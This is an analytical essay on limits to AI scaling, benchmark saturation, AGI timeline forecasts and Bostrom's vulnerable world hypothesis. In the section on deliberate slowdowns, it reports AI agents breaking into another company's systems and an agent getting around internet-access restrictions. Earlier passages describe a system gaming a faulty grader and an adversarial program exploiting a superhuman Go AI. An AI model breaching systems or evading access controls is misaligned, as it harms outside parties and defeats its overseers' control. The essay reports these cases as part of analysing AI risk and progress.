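Under the scaling law, progress requires more text as well as larger models. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people. They expected models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Stanford's annual AI Index repeated those dates in 2026 under the label "peak data", according to Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter*.

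The arithmetic supports a date within that range. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and its paper recommended keeping roughly that ratio. At that ratio, and at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. In the unofficial forum forecast mentioned earlier, frontier models reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. Developers who train smaller models on more text, which makes them cheaper to use, would run out of text sooner.

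Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text up to four times was almost as good as using new text. Four times as many tokens would support a training run 16 times as large, or about 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

Models can generate new text to train on, but Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own output stop improving and can even degenerate. They suggest selecting or improving the output before training on it, as AlphaZero's search does with moves.

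Suppose a model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of 100, and a program can check the answers. In 100 attempts, the model has about a 63% chance of finding at least one solution. Training on the correct solutions makes the next model succeed more often, and that model can then attempt harder problems. The training data are better than the model's usual output because the program has removed the wrong answers.

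Genewein and colleagues also mention data from simulations and from the everyday use of AI by millions or billions of people. Reinforcement learning and other later stages of training have started to use as much computation as the initial training on text, and some now use more. They conclude that a shortage of data could slow progress without fundamentally blocking it. Their argument is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A model can generate any number of examples of historical judgement or management, but it has no similar way to find the good ones.

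### The cost of scaling

The Chinchilla formula implies that halving a model's avoidable prediction loss takes about 100 times as much computation. If one training run costs $1 billion, a run that halves the loss would cost $100 billion at the same prices, and one that halves it again would cost $10 trillion. Moving data between thousands of chips also takes a growing share of training time, so a larger data centre doesn't always deliver its full nominal computing power.

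But effective compute is getting cheaper. If hardware and algorithms improve at the rates Genewein and colleagues use, a fixed budget buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year as the year before, and a hundred times as much after about three years.

People have already mistaken one slowdown for the end of scaling. In late 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor replied that it was premature to declare scaling dead, because nobody had shown that developers had tried many new ideas and failed. But they thought easy scaling had ended with GPT-4, since models of that generation had used most of the readily available text. GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment in February 2025, and GPT-5 used less computation for its initial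 training than GPT-4.5.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the absence of larger models to a shortage of chips and to companies finding cheaper ways to improve their models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the trend to 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them for months, and OpenAI also needed chips to run experiments and serve its users. Epoch's researchers expected the trend to resume with GPT-6. The fall in OpenAI's scores in 2026 fits this explanation better than it fits a permanent limit.

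Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, took a more cautious view of scaling in November 2026. The panel concluded that scaling had produced the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but was now "running into data and compute constraints", so developers were relying more on reasoning and on computation at the time of use (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). It also warned that AI was "not yet paying its way", which matters because investors have to pay for the next increase in scale.

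The panel described a ceiling on a method and didn't predict that capabilities would level off. It concluded that if the current pace continued, the next five years would be as surprising as the previous five. OpenAI's scores don't contradict the panel, because Pachocki doesn't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better algorithms.

Even if spending stopped growing, existing capabilities would become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many more people could therefore use the best model's capabilities, even if those capabilities stopped improving.

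### The abstraction barrier

More text might not help if all of it contains the same ideas. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposed the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, which is that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They could recombine existing ideas with superhuman speed and memory, but would stay within the range of what people had already thought of.

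The report describes a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Lerchner's deeper, philosophical claim is that computation can't discover new basic concepts unless something with experience connects symbols to the physical world.

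The thought experiment doesn't show a limit specific to machines, because a brilliant person in 1650 with the same books wouldn't have found general relativity either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements, so a fair test would let the model do experiments and build on its own results over many generations. Nobody can run the experiment as described, because people before Newton didn't write enough text to train a modern model.

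Game-playing programs give some evidence against a strict barrier at human level. In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that turned out to be strong, though its own network had put the chance of a human player choosing it at one in 10,000. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero that were not present in human chess games. They showed examples to four grandmasters, who then found AlphaZero's moves in new positions more often. This suggests that AlphaZero used patterns that expert players didn't know but could partly learn.

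This doesn't fully answer Lerchner, because people supplied the board and the rules, which are already symbols. A scientist has to decide what to measure. Genewein and colleagues regard the barrier as an open question, and suggest that learning through interaction with the world might overcome it. New concepts would then need testing against reality, so progress could slow to the pace of experiments. They think the barrier might hold back single systems but not large groups of them.

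The claimed proofs of open conjectures in 2026 show that AI systems can go beyond known results. They are weaker evidence that AI systems can come up with new concepts, since a proof can combine familiar methods in a new way.

### Grading superhuman work

Training needs a way to tell better work from worse. In chess, the result of the game does this, however strong the players are. People usually have to judge a legal strategy or a plan for an economy themselves, and they may not recognise an answer that is better than their own.

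A mistaken grader can also make a system worse. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers and gets 50 wrong. A system that answers all 1,000 correctly scores 95%, while one that learns to repeat the grader's 50 mistakes scores 100%. Further training on these grades would reward repeating the mistakes, so the system would stop improving at the grader's level even though it could have done better.

Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could make self-improving AI stall or degenerate. As partial remedies, they describe using AI to create and scale up tests and to help people give feedback faster. For example, a model might point out a possible mistake in a long proof so that a person has to check only one step, which helps because finding a mistake can be much harder than confirming it. But the model might miss the same mistakes as the system it is checking, and Genewein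 and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved.

Grading is already difficult for tasks that look easy to check. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems and uses automatic tests to check solutions. The best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly without having seen any before could therefore score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so the highest scores may partly reflect memory.

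### How long the hard tests lasted

Claims of a limit to AI progress often rest on a test that current models fail. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, seemed to offer strong evidence for such a limit. It gives a system small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.50%.

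Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects models to the games and is the same for every company. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The 37-point difference suggests that a low score does not necessarily show a limit of the model. The foundation did not claim that Astra was human-level AI.

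FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a set of unpublished mathematical problems. Problems in its hardest group, Tier 4, can take specialists weeks. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

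The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% on the full tier would have scored about 9% on the valid problems.

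These results refute the claim that this generation of methods could not do well on such tasks, but they don't rule out a limit beyond what the tests measure. People took the earlier, lower scores as a sign of a limit partly because they assumed that a task far beyond the models of the time would stay that way for years.

### What a full score leaves out

A saturated test can't measure further progress. If one model solves every problem in an hour and its successor solves them in a minute, both score 100%. The successor might also solve much harder problems that the test doesn't contain. Harder tests can distinguish the two models, but someone has to write problems that the best models can't solve, and has to know the answers. METR has a similar problem measuring time horizons, since its longest tasks are too short for the strongest models.

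Models with high scores can also have surprising weaknesses. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best model in a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may have closed that gap. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that many models were still poor at basic office tasks in November 2026.

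Even superhuman game programs have such weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring it into a mistake with a large encircled group of stones. Years of games against ordinary opponents had not revealed this flaw. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

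AI's strengths and weaknesses are so uneven that it is unlikely to reach human level on every task at once. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks to already be superhuman at many of them. Progress could then stop on some tasks and continue on others. It is most likely to stop on tasks where nobody can tell good work from bad, or where learning more requires slow experiments. Tests with an answer key provide little evidence about progress on either kind of task.

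## Forecasts of human-level and superhuman AI, up to December 2026

Researchers have predicted human-level AI for almost as long as they have worked on it, and many of their dates have passed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But in 1985 the most successful AI programs in business were "expert systems", which followed hand-written rules for narrow jobs such as checking orders for computer parts.

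Some recent predictions were also too early. Elon Musk suggested in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, so his prediction could still come true in the next year.

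Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that machines needed about ten more years to beat a top professional, but AlphaGo did it in two. In 2021 a group of forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it was 50%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

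Predictions that a trend is about to flatten also have a poor record. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a Wharton team that fitted curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted that growth would slow. The next model's time horizon was far above their curve. The post accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, as the airspeed record did at about 3,500 km/h, but argues that a trend has no particular reason to flatten at the moment someone analyses it.

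In these examples, the forecasts that were too early were mostly about general ability, and those that were too late were about particular tests. So a forecaster who expects AI to take decades to pass a test because it seems to require general intelligence can be wrong about the test and still right that general intelligence is far off.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked published AI researchers since 2016 when they expect human-level AI. For its latest survey, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

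The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a much higher bar than matching a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, and new wording can't explain it, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical.

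AI Impacts also asked when every occupation could be fully automated. The answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This is odd, since a machine that can do every task can do the tasks that make up any job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though its researchers think the definitions and the form of the questions contribute. A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that respondents weren't thinking carefully, or that they expected people to prefer a human in some jobs. That preference shouldn't matter much, though, because the question was about what machines could do, not whom employers would choose.

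The sample may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts thinks its sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The answers also predate all the models of 2025 and 2026.

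In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI in October 2026, and 22% said it already existed, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. The larger survey asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which clearly don't exist yet, so the two surveys disagree less sharply than their forecast dates suggest.

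### Panels, platforms and scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel of experts repeatedly, so it can track how their views change. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

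If there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The date with an unconditional 50% chance must then be later than 2050, the year people often quote as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* objects that superforecasters have forecast computing power very inaccurately, and that their track record is mainly in predicting near-term political events. The reply still accepts their forecasts as weak evidence.

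Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them at any time. It scores forecasts when a question is settled, which rewards accuracy but gives little feedback on events years away. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The first question requires one system to pass four tests, including a conversation test and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The second requires a harder conversation test and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

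The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, extrapolates trends and models how AI would speed up its own development. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of an AI company's programmers was then in 2028, and Lifland's was in 2030.

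| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI can do all of an AI company's coding | 2028 or 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | one system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | one system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
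| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | every occupation can be automated | 2098 |

The dates span 70 years, and a single survey accounts for 56 of those years, so the wording of the question matters at least as much as who answers it. The dates from Metaculus's two questions differ by four years, although many of the same people probably answered both. Forecasters also disagree about the timing itself. The institute's panel gives a later date than the AI Impacts question about every task, even though its forecast doesn't require robots and the AI Impacts question does.

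### How METR measures a time horizon

Trend extrapolation projects a measure of AI progress forward instead of asking people for a date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which has since become the most common measure to extrapolate.

METR first pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the task to an AI agent, usually six times. There are more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score all of them automatically. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time t that a person needs. It has the form

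P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% time horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values imply that b is about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about two minutes at 95%, a standard that Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* says real work often requires. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

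METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of about its 50% horizon length, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Giving the agent more attempts would help only with the mixed group.

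Small gains in reliability can let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, finishes 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives this kind of explanation for why coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025. He had just been preparing a video about why experts' timelines were getting longer.

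### From 16 hours to a working year

METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The horizon would have to double about seven times from 16 hours to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach a working year after seven doublings, which take 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.7 years at the slower one. That would be late 2027 or late 2029. At the AI Futures Project's four months per doubling, it would be mid-2028.

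The calculation is very sensitive to the starting point. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, so uncertainty about one model's current horizon can move the date by 11 months at the faster rate and by two years at the slower one. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), David Rein of METR says, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

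METR's estimates are noisiest for the longest time horizons, because METR runs out of tasks long enough to show where a model's success rate falls. Models with true horizons of 20 hours and 100 hours would get similar results, so METR marks every value above 16 hours as unreliable.

Even a correct extrapolation wouldn't give a date for human-level AI. METR compares the agents with people new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be. Wiblin notes that someone who knows the software well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, and closing a tenfold gap takes 3.3 more doublings. METR (2026) also reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. That is a lag of five to seven doublings, or at least another 1.3 years if both grow at the same pace.

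Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph is almost no help in predicting when AI will replace workers, because its tasks rarely penalize mistakes and never involve other people or agents, and the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low standard.

METR concedes most of the criticisms of its tasks. In response to the criticism about other kinds of work, it cites its own *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting levels. Errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time. The criticisms therefore weaken the claim that a model can do 16 hours of work more than the claim that time horizons double every few months.

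People also can't tell from the trend which abilities will arrive first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that suddenly improved at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

### Horizons on real work

In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these projections with data from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores give horizons 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and the original *AI 2027* scenario gives horizons more than 100 times as long as either. He also argues that the gap is growing.

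OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published the same month, reports success rates for two lengths of task that researchers gave to agents. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each range gives approximate horizons:

| 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
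| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon agrees with Naam's, but partly by luck, because the fit has only two data points and doesn't adjust for bad requests. His claim about slow growth also holds at 80%. Rounding in the published percentages could move each 80% horizon by about four minutes, so the data show no clear growth.

The 50% horizon, by contrast, doubled roughly every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend, though it is still far below METR's. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at finishing long tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones. That is useful to a researcher who can check the results and discard failures, but much less useful for running a laboratory without people.

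Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. OpenAI estimates how long a task would take a person instead of timing anyone. Its tasks also come from a working research organisation, where METR would expect agents to do worse. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder tasks, the models improved more than the table shows.

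Google's chart, as Naam describes it, covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, used Naam's comparison to answer a critic who had argued that exponential trends in METR's horizons and other measures imply very short timelines. The critic could reply, as Naam considers, that exponential growth would soon close the gap, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. That reply works only if horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks, and at 80% success OpenAI's real-work horizons apparently haven't.

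Agents did worse still on open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them based on poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But the agents failed mostly in judgement, which METR's automatically scored tasks hardly test.

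### From human level to superintelligence

Forecasters disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, and even more about how long superintelligence would take to follow. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from matching the best programmers to superintelligence in nine months. In the Cybernews survey, 6% of researchers thought superintelligence already existed and 13% thought it was more than 25 years away.

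Most of this disagreement is about whether AI will take over AI research and how much that would help. The second question depends on the growth models discussed earlier. *AI 2027* assumes research becomes many times faster as AI takes over more of it. Respondents who expect progress to take decades must think something will slow the process, such as the need for experiments or chips, or the difficulty of finding new ideas.

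The time from human-level AI to superintelligence depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose superintelligence needs a thousand times the effective compute of human-level AI. At the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, this takes three years. If AI speeds growth up to tenfold every three months, it takes nine months. If spending levels off and growth slows to tenfold every three years, it takes nine years. Nobody knows how much more compute superintelligence would need, and it could be ten times as much or a billion times.

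The interval also depends on how human-level AI is defined. If the term means machines that can do every task better than people, most of the progress needed for superhuman AI may already have been made by the time they arrive. A system that only matches a typical person could still be far from outperforming a large group of experts, though many copies working together might close some of that gap. Genewein and colleagues treat such collectives as one route to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and self-improvement, and say that several routes could operate at once.

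They give no date. They point out that when growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the assumptions produce enormous differences in the result, so a median date may not be much use for making decisions.

Some forecasters changed their minds in late 2026 because METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. thezvi also calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to full self-improvement in less than a year. OpenAI sets a slower target in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

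### Slowing down on purpose

People could also decide to stop or slow AI development before it reaches any technical limit. This became a practical question for forecasters in 2026, when OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

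According to Wiblin, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of progress. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this wasn't enough. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his view that companies overstate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could stop on its own.

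A two-week pause would add only about 2% to the 1.7 years in the faster extrapolation. A lasting slowdown would matter far more. If horizons doubled every 89 days for a year and then only half as fast, they would take 2.4 years to reach one working year instead of 1.7.

A restriction may also slow progress by less than it seems. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the free chips, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restriction did little to reduce the total amount of training. OpenAI concludes that discussions about pace need to cover how companies use the chips a restriction frees.

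Forecasts also differ in whether they allow for a slowdown. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so its estimate of 2042 doesn't account for a long ban. Metaculus asks when something will happen, so its forecasters must account for the chance that governments or companies prevent it. Extrapolations of time horizons usually assume that nobody intervenes. If a forecaster expects human-level AI in 2030 without a slowdown, but sees a 40% chance of a pause that would delay it by five years, the average date is 2032, although the most likely date is still 2030.

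As with the bank run, a widely believed forecast could also change the outcome. A forecast of superintelligence in 2028 might lead governments to slow development, or lead companies and countries to race.

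## 2019 to 2025: why greater capability can create urgent problems

Advances in science and technology have produced urgent problems in at least four ways, and more capable AI could do the same.

Research can reveal a danger that already exists. Refrigerators in the 1920s contained toxic gases that sometimes leaked and killed people, so chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are far less poisonous and don't burn. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and break down ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Their report made the problem urgent, but the damage had begun years earlier and would have continued if nobody had measured it.

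Invention can create new dangers. Until 1945 nobody could destroy a city with a single bomb, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Nuclear research helped create that danger, whereas more research on the ozone layer could only help. Undiscovered software flaws are an intermediate case, because whoever finds one can either repair it or use it to attack.

Progress can also leave less time to respond to a familiar danger. In the 1950s a Soviet bomber would have taken hours to reach the United States. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour, so a president would have only minutes to decide what to do.

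And solving one problem usually exposes others. The philosopher Karl Popper described the growth of knowledge as a cycle:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂.

People start with a problem, propose a tentative theory, eliminate its errors by testing and criticism, and arrive at a new problem, which they often couldn't have stated at the start. For example, the gases that replaced CFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a much older example. Farming fed far more people than hunting and gathering, but it also led to organised armies and to crowded settlements where disease spread easily.

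### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

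Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from preparing an attack, and no institution can reliably solve global problems when national security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

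He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | whoever launches nuclear missiles first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | very many people gain from an action that does a little harm | greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
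| 0 | a technology has a hidden risk that nobody meant to take | a physics experiment sets off a reaction that destroys the planet |

Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough to make one, and one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today. That is more than ten times the number of cities with over a million inhabitants. Physicists could hardly have kept the method secret, because persuading colleagues to stop publishing would have meant explaining the danger to them.

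Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new technology would require. It could be one or many thousands. The estimate assumes that the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude. Halving the number of would-be attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5 to 10% of that range.

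Nuclear history also shows how a hidden risk could arise. Before the first test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a bomb called Castle Bravo would release 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two kinds of lithium would not contribute. If the atmosphere had been easy to ignite, a similar mistake in 1945 could have ended life on Earth.

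Bostrom thinks halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He supports delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he thinks most vulnerabilities could be handled only with both extremely effective preventive policing by states and a world government strong enough to make states cooperate. To illustrate this policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

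He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never allow reform. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. He argues for building the capacity early because someone could turn a published laboratory result into a weapon within days, while a surveillance system would take years to set up.

### Objections to the hypothesis

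In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that engineers build each technology on earlier ones, rather than drawing inventions at random, so researchers could map which technologies lead to which and find the dangerous ones in advance. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals rather than a criticism. Bostrom had also loosened his urn metaphor by imagining balls with textures that hint at their colour, and elastic bands that pull out other balls with the one drawn. The two differ mainly about how much foresight is possible. Like the physicists' warning, a detailed map would also show attackers where to look.

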